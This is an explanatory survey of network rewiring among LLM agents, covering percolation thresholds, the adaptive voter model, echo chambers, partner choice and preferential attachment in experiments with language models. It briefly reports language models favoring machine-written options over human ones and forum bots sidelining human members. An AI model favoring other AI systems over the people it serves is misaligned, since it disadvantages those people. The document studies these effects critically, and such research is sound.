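# Network rewiring among AI agents and sudden shifts in system behavior

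## What network rewiring is and why it is counted as a risk

Network rewiring is a change in who interacts with whom. Participants drop links, add links or switch partners, or someone outside the network makes these changes. Researchers who study groups of AI agents count rewiring as a risk because the pattern of links affects how the whole group behaves, and a gradual change in that pattern can sometimes cause a sudden change in behavior. The agents are mostly LLM agents, which are programs that use a large language model to take actions and exchange messages with other agents. The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers the risk in one paragraph. The mathematics behind that paragraph is much older and comes largely from physics and sociology.

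### Nodes, links and adaptive networks

In a small example network of five agents, a shopping agent buys translations from a translation agent, product searches from a search agent and settlement from a payment agent. The search agent also uses the payment agent. A scheduling agent has just gone online and has not traded yet. Each agent is a node, and each trading relationship is a link. A node's degree is the number of links it has: 3 for shopping, 2 each for search and payment, 1 for translation and 0 for scheduling. Each of the four links counts toward the degree of two nodes, so the mean degree is 8/5, or 1.6. A component is a set of nodes that can all reach one another along links. This network has two components, the four trading agents and the scheduling agent by itself.

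Centrality measures how prominent or influential a node's position is. The simplest measure is degree, by which the shopping agent is the most central of the five. Brooks (2023), in *A tutorial on networks in social systems*, points out that a centrality score is meaningful only in comparison with other nodes, and that a simple count of links ignores whether a node's partners are important. If the translation agent stops selling to the shopping agent and sells to the payment agent instead, the payment agent has three links and becomes the most central. The mean degree is still 1.6, so an observer who tracked only the total number of links would miss the change.

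The cryptocurrency exchange OKX is launching a market of this kind, where AI agents hire each other and settle payments autonomously (PYMNTS, *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business*, 2026). Mastercard has a service for payments between agents (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other*, 2026).

Network research long treated two subjects separately, according to *Modeling Complex Systems with Adaptive Networks* (Sayama, Pestov and colleagues, 2013). In dynamics *on* a network, something flows over fixed links, as when the search agent quotes a false price and the error travels to its customers and then to theirs. In dynamics *of* a network, the links themselves change, as when the marketplace signs up new sellers every month. In an adaptive network, each process drives the other. Customers who receive the false price drop the search agent, and their remaining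 links determine which prices they hear next. A common example outside AI is an epidemic in which people avoid infected acquaintances, which changes the contacts along which the disease spreads.

Berner, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Dynamical Networks*, put the same distinction into two equations. Write x for the states of all the nodes and l for the state of all the links. An adaptive network follows

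dx/dt = f(x, l) and dl/dt = h(x, l).

The states and the links each change in a way that depends on the other. If the links are fixed, the right-hand equation drops out. If somebody changes them on a schedule, h depends only on time and not on the node states x. Berner and colleagues reserve the word "adaptive" for systems in which h depends on x.

### The argument of Hammond and colleagues

Hammond and colleagues sort the dangers of multi-agent systems into three failure modes (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven risk factors, one of which is network effects. These factors are largely independent of the agents' precise incentives, so agents that each do their own job properly can still form a network that does harm.

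Network rewiring starts with agents' choices about whom to interact with. AI systems may come to interact more with other AI systems than with people because the other systems are available, respond quickly, cost less or are easier to connect to, or simply because of bias. If many agents share this preference, some AI systems may become more central than anyone intended, and resources or power may become more unequal. Rewiring could also cause a phase transition, a change in the behavior of a whole system when a parameter crosses a threshold. Here the parameter is some feature of the links between agents, such as how many there are.

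They see two routes to such a threshold, one natural and one artificial. In the natural route, global trade shifts from dealings between people, which are expensive, to dealings between AI agents, which are cheap, and this creates many new links between sellers and buyers. In the artificial route, a model developer releases an update that inadvertently connects or disconnects a vast number of the agents and applications that depend on the model. Cheap trade can produce what Berner and colleagues call an adaptive network, where each round of dealing influences the next round of links, so the change may feed on itself. The update is an external shock that can do damage without any feedback.

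Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that existing systems have such problems, but they expect AI to make the instabilities harder to diagnose and mitigate. Software is easy to copy, so the networks may be much larger. Agents transmit information and act faster than people do. A general-purpose agent can deal with many kinds of partner, which makes connections denser. Changes in the links may also be less transparent than they are among people and firms. These are reasons to expect that sudden shifts will be harder to find and fix, but they don't establish whether shifts will also be more frequent.

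The evidence behind the survey's paragraph is thin. It includes analogies to power blackouts, stock market flash crashes and ecosystem collapses, which show that networks can fail in ways their parts do not. It also includes studies in which language models favored the output of other models, and an anecdote about an online forum where bots meant to enliven the discussion ended up talking among themselves and sidelined the human members. The anecdote comes from a personal communication from Jan Kulveit, one of the survey's 44 authors, and the survey calls the episode harmless.

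Hammond and colleagues cite no experiment in which rewiring among AI agents caused a sudden shift. In one of their own experiments, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles, and the share of factual questions it could still answer correctly from the text fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. The errors were passed down a fixed chain, so rewiring didn't cause the drop. Their discussion of phase transitions includes a mathematical result in which a small change in how much learning agents explore can alter the number and stability of a game's equilibria, but the critical parameter is part of the learning rule, and no links change. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the survey, wrote in *New Report* (2025) that most of the dynamics the survey covers "have not yet emerged". It has invited proposals for research on which network structures make groups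 of AI agents robust or fragile.

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026), LLM agents play a game in rounds and, after each round, decide whether to keep or drop a partner or link to a stranger the program picks at random. The experiment varies the starting network and the language model and tracks both cooperation and links, so it covers both halves of an adaptive network, the effect of links on behavior and the effect of behavior on links. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) covers only the first half. Its 1,040 simulations show that the structure of group interactions can determine whether a behavior spreads in a sudden jump, and tests on 22 language models point to the same effect. This is good evidence that links affect behavior, but it leaves open whether agents choosing their own links would move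 toward the threshold for such a jump or away from it.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists multi-agent risks as a separate category. This category is broader than rewiring, and its definition includes cascading failures that arise from the structure of multi-agent systems. One comment in the survey describes these systems as more of a catalyst for other risks than a risk of their own. That description fits rewiring fairly well, because a changed network does harm only when it spreads something harmful or stops carrying something useful.

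### A threshold in the random network

The best-understood threshold in network theory applies even when the nodes have no intelligence. In the standard model, each pair among a large number n of agents is linked with the same small probability p, independently of all other pairs. The mean degree is c = p(n − 1). When c is above the threshold, the network has a giant component, meaning a connected group that holds a sizeable share of all agents however large n becomes.

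Brooks derives the answer in a few steps. Let u be the share of agents outside the giant component. For an agent to be outside, every other agent must fail to connect it. Any particular other agent fails to do so in one of two cases: there is no link between them, which has probability 1 − p, or there is a link but the other agent is outside too, which has probability pu. All n − 1 others must fail, so

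u = (1 − p + pu)^(n − 1).

For large n the right-hand side approaches exp(−c(1 − u)). With S = 1 − u for the share inside the giant component, this becomes

S = 1 − exp(−cS).

S = 0 always solves the equation. A second, positive solution exists only if the right-hand side has a slope greater than 1 at S = 0. That slope is c, so the threshold is a mean degree of exactly 1. Intuitively, a new agent reached by following a link has on average c further links to follow, so the trail can continue indefinitely only if c is above 1.

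| Mean degree c | Share of agents in the largest connected group |
|---|---|
| below 1 | close to 0 |
| 1.1 | about 18% |
| 1.5 | about 58% |
| 2 | about 80% |

If 450,000 links connect a million agents at random, each agent has 0.9 links on average, and a false price that every agent passes on reaches only a tiny fraction of them, wherever it starts. Adding another 100,000 random links raises the average to 1.1 and connects about 176,000 agents into one group. A false price that starts anywhere in that group can reach every agent in it.

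The transition is still continuous, because the measured quantity, here S, grows from zero. Just above the threshold, S is roughly 2(c − 1), so at a mean degree of 1.01 the giant component holds only about 2 percent of the agents. In an abrupt transition, S would jump from zero to, say, half the network, with no values in between. The two are easy to confuse. In 2009, Achlioptas and colleagues proposed rules for choosing which candidate links to add to a network. Under these rules the large component seemed to appear in a jump, which became known as "explosive percolation". *Explosive percolation in graphs* (Fortunato and Radicchi, 2011) reports simulations consistent with later mathematical work showing that the transition is continuous. A steep curve in a simulation is therefore weak evidence of a jump, and experiments with a few dozen LLM agents will be even harder to interpret.

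Rewiring can, however, make large connected groups appear abruptly. *Discontinuous transition in explosive percolation via local suppression* (Cho, 2025) describes a model in which links are added at random, one at a time. After each addition, nodes near the new link rearrange their own links to attach to the smallest groups within reach. This holds back the growth of large groups until, at a critical density of links, one appears all at once. No node needs an overview of the network, and in the tree-shaped version of the model, fewer than three nodes on average rewire after each new link, even at the threshold. Small local adjustments are enough to make the transition abrupt in this model, but its nodes are abstract and follow one fixed rule, so it is not a forecast for AI agents.

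Abrupt transitions often come with hysteresis, or dependence on history, in which the system switches at one parameter value on the way up and at a lower one on the way down. Suppose, with invented figures, that buyers move to an agent-run marketplace once the mean degree there reaches 3. Their arrival makes the marketplace worth staying in, so they leave only when the mean degree falls below 2. At 2.5 the marketplace may be full or deserted, depending on its past, and removing the last few links that triggered the move will not reverse it. The random network does not show hysteresis, because removing links at random shrinks the giant component along the same curve by which it grew. But Berner and colleagues list hysteresis among the known phenomena of adaptive networks.

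Much of this may not carry over to real networks. Newman (2003), in *The structure and function of complex networks*, writes that the random network "makes a good straw man", since real networks have tight clusters and communities, and a few nodes with very many links. These differences move the threshold for a giant component. If links are random apart from a given distribution of degrees, a giant component exists when the sum of k(k − 2)p_k over all degrees k is positive, where p_k is the share of nodes with degree k. If 60 percent of agents have one link, 2 percent have ten and the rest have none, the mean degree is only 0.8, but the sum is positive. The few hubs then hold together a giant component containing about 15 percent of the agents.

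The role of density is also less obvious than Hammond and colleagues suggest. A very dense network is far above this particular threshold, so losing some links will hardly break it up. On Moltbook, a social network of AI agents, nearly all users belong to one giant component if the direction of links is ignored, according to *Emergence of fragility in LLM-based social networks* (2026), an AIhub interview with the researcher Francesco Bertolotti. The group whose members can all reach one another when direction counts is much smaller.

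In the random network, links form by chance and nodes don't react to anything. The models where nodes do react include three mechanisms. Agents may drop partners who differ from them until the network splits. They may link to whatever is already prominent, which concentrates influence. Links and behavior may also stabilize each other up to a threshold, beyond which the system changes abruptly and is hard to restore.

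## Dropping partners who differ: how a network splits

Suppose that every agent in a marketplace uses one of two message formats, and that agents with different formats find it hard to trade. When two such agents meet, one can adopt the other's format or replace the other with a partner that uses its own. If agents mostly change formats, the marketplace will probably settle on one format, but if they mostly change partners, it may split into two markets that no longer trade with each other. The adaptive voter model is the standard mathematical description of this choice. Each node holds one of two opinions, where an "opinion" can be any state that one node can copy from another, including a message format.

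### The adaptive voter model

Vazquez, Eguíluz and San Miguel (2007), in *Generic absorbing transition in coevolution dynamics*, give each node one of two opinions at random and link it to μ randomly chosen others. They then repeat the same procedure many times:

1. Pick a random node and one of its neighbors.
2. If the two agree, do nothing.
3. If they disagree, then with probability p the node drops the link and connects to a random node that shares its opinion. Otherwise it copies the neighbor's opinion.

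The number of links never changes, so the mean degree stays at μ. The probability p sets how fast links change compared with opinions. At p = 0 the network is fixed, and at p = 1 no agent changes its opinion.

Change can happen only at a link between two nodes that disagree, which Vazquez and colleagues call an active link. Once the last active link has gone, the system freezes. A short count shows when active links die out. Suppose they are rare. Rewiring removes one of them. Copying removes one too, but the node that changed its mind now disagrees with its other μ − 1 neighbors, nearly all of whom shared its old opinion. Copying therefore adds μ − 2 active links on balance. The average change per event is

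(1 − p)(μ − 2) − p,

which equals zero at

p_c = (μ − 2)/(μ − 1).

With four links per node, the threshold is p = 2/3. Each event adds an average of 0.5 active links at p = 0.5 and removes an average of 0.4 at p = 0.8.

Below the threshold, active links multiply whenever they become rare, so disagreement settles at a steady level. The continual rewiring keeps the network connected, while the share of nodes with each opinion drifts up and down by chance. Eventually one opinion reaches 100 percent, after a time roughly proportional to the number of nodes. Above the threshold, active links disappear much faster, in a time that grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. Neither opinion's share has moved far from half by then, so the network freezes as two large groups that agree internally and have no links between them.

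The formula describes the mechanism correctly but overestimates the value of p at which the switch occurs. In simulations with four links per node and up to 4,000 nodes, Vazquez and colleagues found the switch at about p = 0.38, far below 2/3. The count above treats active links as independent, but copying creates them in bunches around a single node. If that node changes state again, the whole bunch becomes inactive at once, so disagreement is easier to eliminate than the formula implies.

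*Analytical calculation of fragmentation transitions in adaptive networks* (Böhme and Gross, 2010) estimates the threshold more accurately by counting bunches of active links. If every node has three links, copying creates a bunch of two active links. The next event in that bunch always leaves a single active link, and with probability (1 − p)/2 it also creates a new bunch nearby. The single link creates another bunch with probability 1 − p. Each bunch therefore leads to 3(1 − p)/2 new ones on average, and disagreement dies out when this number is below 1, which means p above 1/3, compared with 1/2 from the simple formula. A refined version that lets degrees vary agrees closely with the paper's simulations of a million nodes when the mean degree is low.

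Denser networks are harder to split. *General coevolution of topology and dynamics in networks* (Herrera, Cosenza and colleagues, 2011) confirms this in a simulation of networks with a mean degree of 8.

| Mean degree | Threshold from the simple formula | More accurate threshold | Source of the more accurate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | Calculation by Böhme and Gross |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.38 | Simulation by Vazquez and colleagues |
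| 8 | 0.86 | 0.65 | Simulation by Herrera and colleagues |

If AI agents each have many partners, as Hammond and colleagues expect, this kind of split would occur only if they resolved most of their disagreements by changing partners.

### How the rule for new links changes the outcome

Nodes in the basic model always reconnect to a node that agrees with them. Herrera and colleagues compared nine rewiring rules on a network of 3,200 nodes with 320 different opinions. Under each rule, a node drops a neighbor that agrees, one that disagrees or a random one, and then connects to a node from one of the same three categories. The choice of new partner mattered more than the choice of which neighbor to drop. Only two rules produced a transition to a fragmented network as rewiring became more frequent, and in both the node connects to one with the same opinion after dropping either a neighbor that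 disagrees or a random one.

The preference for similar partners also had to be very strong for the network to split. In a test with 200 nodes, where most of the dropped links were between nodes that differed, the network split only when about 94 percent of new links went to similar nodes. With a somewhat weaker preference, it stayed connected but kept several opinions for so long that, in practice, it would never reach agreement.

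Rick Durrett and colleagues examined two of these rules more closely in 2012, and Shi, Mucha and Durrett (2013) summarize the results in *A multi-opinion evolving voter model with infinitely many phase transitions*. The simulations had 100,000 nodes and a mean degree of 4. When nodes reconnected to anyone at random and each opinion started with half the nodes, the network split with both opinions intact if p was above about 0.74. As p fell below that value, the minority's final share shrank gradually, to about 12 percent at p = 0.5 and close to zero at p = 0. When nodes reconnected only to the like-minded, the minority ended near zero at every p below the threshold and kept its full original share above it. The change is therefore abrupt only under this second rule, where a slight increase in rewiring can determine whether a minority all but disappears or keeps its full share. With random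 reconnection, the threshold also depends on the minority's initial share, according to *The Evolving Voter Model on Thick Graphs* (2015).

These results seem to conflict with those of Herrera and colleagues, who saw no fragmentation under random reconnection. This is probably because they kept copying frequent in that comparison, so rewiring made up at most about 63 percent of the changes, below 74 percent.

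A second apparent conflict is that Vazquez and colleagues describe the transition as continuous, although the final size of the minority jumps at the threshold. They measure the density of active links, which falls smoothly to zero as p approaches that threshold. Monitoring disagreement in a marketplace might therefore give some warning of a split that monitoring only the number of separate markets would not.

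Other changes to the model can make the transition sharper, move it or remove it. In *Fragmentation transitions in a coevolving nonlinear voter model* (2017), Min and San Miguel changed how strongly a node responds to disagreement among its neighbors and found strictly discontinuous transitions. In their *Aging in coevolving voter models* (2025), the chance of a change depends on how long a node has held its opinion or how long a link has existed. Aging nodes and aging links move the threshold in opposite directions.

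*Noise in Coevolving Networks* (Diakonova, Eguíluz and San Miguel, 2014) showed that the transition disappears if every node sometimes changes its opinion at random. The system never freezes, because a random change can always create new disagreement. If only some nodes change at random, there is still a threshold, but at a higher rate of rewiring. Whether groups of LLM agents have a sharp threshold may therefore depend on how consistently each agent keeps its position.

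### Echo chambers among LLM agents

An echo chamber is a group whose members hear mostly from others who agree with them. Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, looked for echo chambers in populations of 50 agents that argued about gun control or abortion. They took the agents' starting positions from Reddit comments. Some agents followed a formula that averaged their neighbors' positions with their own original one. The others ran on Phi-4, a fairly small language model, and read what their neighbors had written before replying in words. A separate program scored each reply from −1 to +1. The researchers tried nine mixes of the two types, from all formula to all Phi-4, with three kinds of starting network, in 540 runs total.

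The all-LLM populations were less polarized than the all-formula populations. The variance of their opinions was 0.26 against 0.62 on gun control, and 0.35 against 0.58 on abortion. Like-minded clusters still formed in every mix. Jiang and colleagues measured this clustering with modularity, which compares the share of links that fall within groups with the share expected by chance. Even the all-LLM networks scored far above randomized networks in which each agent had the same number of links, though their clusters were weaker than those of the formula agents.

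A fixed rule, rather than the language model, chose each agent's neighbors. After each round, it discarded every link and connected each agent to the five others whose current opinions were closest to its original position. Such a rule will produce clusters in almost any population with a reasonable spread of opinions. The starting network made no detectable difference because the rule erased it after the first round. The experiment is good evidence about how Phi-4 agents argue when a program surrounds them with like-minded neighbors, but it doesn't show that they would choose such neighbors. It also doesn't test the gradual rewiring of the voter model, because no link survives unless the rule picks it again.

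The lower polarization came with a higher total cost, which Jiang and colleagues calculated from each agent's disagreement with its neighbors and its distance from its own original position. All-LLM populations ended with about 5.6 times the lowest possible cost on the same network, compared with 1.1 times for the formula agents. About half of the gap arose because LLM agents had moved away from their original positions. The comparison favors the formula agents because they choose their opinions to minimize their own part of this cost, while the LLM agents are never shown it. Still, the result is a reason not to treat converging opinions as a sign that agents have resolved their differences.

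A network can be segregated even when its agents hold a narrow range of opinions. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, ran 991 simulations of 100 LLM agents that could follow and unfollow each other. Populations with uniform personalities held a narrower range of opinions than those with varied personalities, but were more segregated into camps. Bin Tareaf calls this combination "consensual echo chambers". Monitoring only the spread of opinions would have made the uniform populations look healthier.

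Gu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Driven Agents for Simulating Echo Chamber Formation*, used a language model to help rewire the network. The model scores how compatible two users are based on their recent posts. Agents are then more likely to unfollow users with low scores and follow users with high ones. The model's scores determine which users count as similar, but the researchers built in the tendency for dissimilar users to separate.

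The choice of model still mattered. In a simulated debate about COVID-19 vaccines, ChatGPT agents tended to split into opposing camps, while Gemini agents tended toward agreement. Gu and colleagues suggest that Gemini's training may have made it more positive about vaccines. They ran a second test starting from real Twitter data on the same subject, where the modularity was 0.71. It ended at 0.69 with ChatGPT agents and at 0.73 with agents running on Gemma, an open model from Google. This test is weak evidence that LLM agents divide a network, because the users were already divided at the start and the modularity changed little.

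The strongest evidence that LLM agents can separate by themselves comes from Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*. They simulated thousands of agents, mainly with ChatGPT, in discussions of party preference, gun control and abortion. Each agent chose to talk to an existing contact or a random new agent, wrote a message to persuade the other, and updated its own opinion from the messages it received. No agent was told to prefer similar partners, but the share of interactions within the same camp rose to between 49 and 88 percent, depending on the topic. The share of neutral agents fell from 40 percent to 22.5 percent on party preference and to 0.4 percent on gun control. In the abortion debate, the agents formed two communities, one on each side.

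Piao and colleagues also replaced the agents' self-chosen network with a random or static one, and a single camp then came to dominate. This matches the voter model, where a fixed network leads to one opinion and fast rewiring preserves both. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the theory, but it compares self-chosen links with imposed ones. Because it did not test a range of rewiring speeds, it can't show whether the outcome changes abruptly at a particular speed.

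Unlike the model's nodes, the agents also had a bias toward the left. Right-leaning agents sometimes moved left after talking to someone who agreed with them, but left-leaning agents did not move right. This bias may explain part of the one-camp result. When the researchers told agents to check their own statements for consistency, the two camps became balanced and polarization remained. The check reduced unexplained changes of opinion by 9 to 52 percent, and those that remained are the kind of randomness that can blur or remove the threshold.

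Links can influence opinions even when agents can't choose their links. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) reports that, on networks the researchers built, more homophily (links between similar agents) reduced contact with opposing opinions and could keep a population fragmented. Both halves of the feedback loop therefore have some support in LLM agents. Most of this evidence comes from debates about politics, a subject on which language models have learned from a vast amount of text by people who were divided. Agents that buy translations or settle invoices might behave quite differently.

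### Partner choice and cooperation

Leaving a partner can also be useful. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, eight LLM agents start with a dollar each and play a 16-round game. An agent that cooperates pays 5 cents for every neighbor, and each neighbor receives 10 cents. An agent that defects pays nothing and keeps whatever it receives. A link between two cooperators therefore earns each of them 5 cents a round, while a link to a defector costs a cooperator 5 cents. Agents that see their neighbors' last moves have good reason to keep links to cooperators and drop links to defectors.

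The links changed much as this reasoning predicts. In groups that ran entirely on Mistral or Llama3, agents cooperated in 86 to 100 percent of decisions and added links. Groups of Gemma3 agents cooperated in only 19 to 76 percent, depending on the starting network, and lost links. In groups that mixed four models, the mean degree rose from 2.5 to 5 on one starting network and from 3.5 to 5.75 on another.

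These numbers warrant caution. The models are small and free to download, and eight agents can have at most seven links each. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction effects among LLM agents change nonlinearly with group size, so eight agents may be a poor guide to 8,000. The eight-agent paper credits the random network's structure for the high cooperation there, but that network was also the sparsest at the start, with a mean degree of 2.5 against 6.25 for the densest. Cooperating with six neighbors costs 30 cents a round and with two costs 10, so the lower cost could explain the difference. The paper also links defection to fragmentation, but a falling mean degree does not show that a group has broken apart.

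Experiments with people give firmer support for the benefits of partner choice. In 2011 David Rand, Samuel Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis had people play an online cooperation game on networks. Cooperation declined over time when partners were fixed, when the program reshuffled them at random and when players could rarely change them. Cooperation stayed high when players could change partners often, because they kept links with cooperators and broke links with defectors.

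This same sorting splits the voter model, where it also requires frequent rewiring. Its value depends on what the partners differ about. Agents protect themselves by leaving a defector or a faulty agent, but if they separate over a message format or a political opinion, they may lose useful trade or information that would correct their errors.

Partner choice may not work equally well for everyone. Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017), in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, point out that the earlier results with people fit two explanations. Selfish players may cooperate to keep profitable partners, or partner choice may help only people who already care about others. LLM agents complicate the question because their apparent motives depend on their instructions. In the eight-agent game, cooperation was 65 percent under neutral instructions, 89 percent when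 agents were told to maximize their own wealth, and 93 percent when they were told to maximize society's wealth.

The choice of partner also has to be deliberate. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) let people change neighbors by moving around a grid and found no noticeable effect on cooperation. Groups of cooperators formed briefly and dissolved within a few rounds. A marketplace that constantly reassigns AI agents to new partners could therefore rewire often and still lose the benefit, unless the agents can choose whom to keep.

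## Linking to the already prominent: how influence concentrates

An easy way for an agent to choose partners is to pick agents that already have many, since a busy seller, for example, is probably a decent one. Network researchers call this tendency preferential attachment. If every newcomer does this, the early leaders keep gaining partners faster than the rest. The shape of the resulting network depends on how strongly agents favor well-connected partners.

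### The rule and its three regimes

Suppose that agents join a network one at a time and that each newcomer makes one link. The probability that it chooses agent i, which already has k_i links, is

P(i) = k_i^γ / Σ_j k_j^γ,

where the sum runs over all existing agents. The power γ measures how strongly newcomers favor popularity. At γ = 0 they ignore it. At γ = 1 an agent with ten times as many links is ten times as likely to be chosen, and at γ = 2 it is a hundred times as likely. Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert made the case γ = 1 famous in 1999, and Paul Krapivsky, Sidney Redner and François Leyvraz worked out what happens on either side of it a year later.

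A star-shaped network shows why γ = 1 is special. The hub has n links, and each of its n partners is linked only to the hub. The hub's weight is n^γ and the partners' weights add up to n, so the next newcomer links to the hub with probability n^γ/(n^γ + n).

| γ | Hub with 10 links | Hub with 100 links | Hub with 10,000 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 56% | 61% | 72% |
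| 1.5 | 76% | 91% | 99% |
| 2 | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |

When γ is below 1, the hub attracts a smaller share of new links as the network grows. Popular agents still have more links than others, but the differences stay modest.

When γ equals 1, the hub attracts half of all newcomers at every network size. It would have to attract every newcomer to keep half of all link ends, because each newcomer adds two, one at itself and one at the agent it chooses. In this regime an agent's links grow roughly as the square root of the network's size, so one of the first agents has on the order of 100 links when there are 10,000 agents. The share of agents with more than k links falls as 1/k², and the network has hubs of many sizes with no dominant one.

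When γ is above 1, the hub attracts new links more strongly as it grows, and a single agent eventually holds most of the links. Starting from a small star, only about 200 of the first 10,000 newcomers would not link to the hub at γ = 1.5, and about nine at γ = 2.

Raising γ from just below 1 to just above it changes how agents choose only slightly, but can therefore change the whole structure of the network. The change is sharp only in very large networks. At γ = 1.1, a hub with 100 links attracts 61 percent of newcomers, compared with 50 percent at γ = 1, a difference that researchers could easily miss in an experiment with a few hundred agents.

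### How language models choose

In *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, Papachristou and Yuan (2024) grew networks of 200 nodes. Each time a node joined, they showed a language model the whole network and asked which existing node the new one should link to. Every model favored well-connected nodes. The preference was weak in GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 tended to pick the most connected nodes, which produced star-like networks.

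Popularity mattered less when the models also knew something about the candidates. Papachristou and Yuan took real friendship networks from three American colleges, a phone network from Andorra and a company's communication network, and offered the models a handful of possible partners each time. They estimated how much popularity, similarity and shared contacts affected the choice. In the friendship network from Caltech, an increase of one standard deviation in similarity multiplied the odds that GPT-4o Mini would choose a candidate by about 8, while the same increase in popularity multiplied them by about 1.4. Similarity was the strongest factor in most of the tests. In the company network, however, agents preferred partners unlike themselves, which Papachristou and Yuan attribute to subordinates seeking out managers, and popularity counted for more.

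Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, compared the models' choices with the proportional rule. They grew networks from four nodes to 1,500. Each newcomer saw a random sample of 10 or 50 existing members with their link counts and chose two or more to link to. When link counts were the only information the models had about members, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout all came closer to always picking the most connected (an infinite γ in the formula) than to choosing in proportion to links.

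This result may partly reflect how little information the models had. As Mehdizadeh and Hilbert acknowledge, a model given only names and link counts will probably use the link counts. When the researchers added one attribute, such as political orientation, age or religious practice, the models weighed popularity against similarity. Some attributes also attracted links themselves. For example, nodes without a college degree linked to nodes with a degree more often than the reverse, so the group with degrees gained more links.

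The experiment's design also limits concentration, whatever the models prefer. Each newcomer sees 50 random members, and in a network of n members the most connected one is among them with probability 50/n. Even if every newcomer links to the top member whenever it appears, that member ends up with only about 220 links in a network of 1,500, or 15 percent of the members. In a network of a million, it would have about 545 links, or 0.05 percent. Concentration therefore depends on which members agents can see as well as on their preferences. A marketplace that shows every buyer the same list of bestsellers removes this limit.

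All these models are old by current standards, so the results are best read as a record of past models. The only trend in the data was that GPT-3.5's successors showed a stronger preference for hubs than GPT-3.5 did.

Links can also concentrate for reasons other than popularity, such as the bias toward other AI systems that Hammond and colleagues mention. In *AI–AI Bias* (2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues had language models choose between two consumer products, academic papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models tended to choose the option with the machine-written description. A preference like this would move links toward AI sellers and toward people who let an AI write their listings. Unlike preferential attachment, it doesn't strengthen as a seller gains links.

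*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market, built by Microsoft researchers, in which AI agents shop for customers and run the businesses they buy from. The models were severely biased toward the first proposal they received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better quality. Links would then go to the fastest sellers. If those sellers could spend their earnings on replying even faster, the bias would work like preferential attachment, but that is conjecture.

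### When agents build a network while they work

The experiments above asked models to pick names from a list. Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, had agents form links while they answered questions or debated. Each agent held one of five pieces of evidence, so it needed others to find the full answer. Every population had two types of agent, which differed in their model, their assigned role or both. The network grew as follows:

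1. The program draws an event. In half of the steps, existing agents approach other existing agents. In the other half a new agent joins, and either it approaches existing agents or they approach it.
2. The program selects the existing agents for each of three attempts. It first draws a type, favoring the type with more past communication, and then a random agent of that type.
3. The approaching agent writes a paragraph to persuade the other to collaborate.
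4. The other agent accepts or refuses. If it accepts, it decides how much text, how many rounds of conversation and how much reasoning effort to allow. These amounts become the weight of the link.

The program then rescales the weights so that every step adds the same total weight. The paper describes a testbed of 100 agents, but the default settings produce about 54, since they start with four agents and add a newcomer in half of the 100 steps.

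Zhang and Krishnamurthy measured a type's influence as its outgoing communication divided by its incoming communication, so an influential type is one that others listen to more than it listens to them. When the types differed only in their model, the stronger model usually had more influence. For example, GPT-4.1 had more influence than GPT-4.1-mini, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had more than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Commercial models also generally had more influence than open ones.

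An agent's assigned role could reverse this order. When every agent ran on the same model, agents told to explain had more influence than those told to verify, and agents told to argue for a position had more than those told to oppose it. These gaps generally remained when the verifiers and opponents ran on a stronger model than their counterparts. Zhang and Krishnamurthy call this a glass ceiling, by analogy with qualified people who can't reach senior positions.

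To test whether the gaps mattered, the researchers froze the finished networks and let the agents exchange information for five rounds on each of 50 questions. The share of correct agents rose and the share that made things up fell when the prominent agents were also the reliable ones, but errors spread when the prominent agents were less reliable. The paper lists Gemini 3.5 Flash as the model for every agent in this test, so the difference apparently came from the agents' roles rather than from weaker models at the center.

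Zhang and Krishnamurthy's remedy was to subtract a fixed amount from the weight of every link from the favored type to the other type. Accuracy rose modestly in networks where the favored type was unreliable and gradually declined in networks where it was reliable. An operator would therefore have to know whether the favored agents are reliable before using this method, and an operator who knew that might do better to fix the unreliable agents.

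The experiment is less autonomous than its title suggests, because the program itself shows prominent types more often. With the default settings and equal numbers of each type, the chance that the program draws a given type is roughly

0.8 × (its share of past communication) + 0.1.

A type with 70 percent of past communication thus gets 66 percent of new opportunities. Because this is slightly less than its current share, the program can't sustain a lead unless the agents' own choices also favor that type. But the program does magnify those choices. In a simplified version of the model, a steady tilt of 4 percentage points in what agents accept becomes a lead of about 10 points in a type's share of communication.

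The program also picks individuals at random within each type, so a popular agent is no more likely to appear than an obscure one of the same type. The feedback works only between the two types, so the program doesn't test whether one agent can capture most of the links, as happens when γ is above 1.

The prompts further complicate the interpretation. They include the name of the other agent's model, so an agent may accept GPT-4.1 because of its reputation rather than anything it wrote. They also instruct agents to judge reliability partly by how persuasive and confident a pitch is, which plausibly favors an explainer over a verifier.

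A more important limitation for sudden shifts is that the paper's theorem assumes a single stable equilibrium. If θ is a type's share of communication and F(θ) is the share of new communication it can expect, then θ drifts toward F(θ) and settles where F(θ) = θ. If F rises gently, there is one such point, and every network ends up there. If F is S-shaped, there can be three, two of them stable, and a small push could then move the network from one stable outcome to the other. The condition offered to justify assuming a single equilibrium requires past prominence to have only a weak effect on new links. Because the theorem rules out jumps by assumption, it can't serve as evidence that agent networks don't have them.

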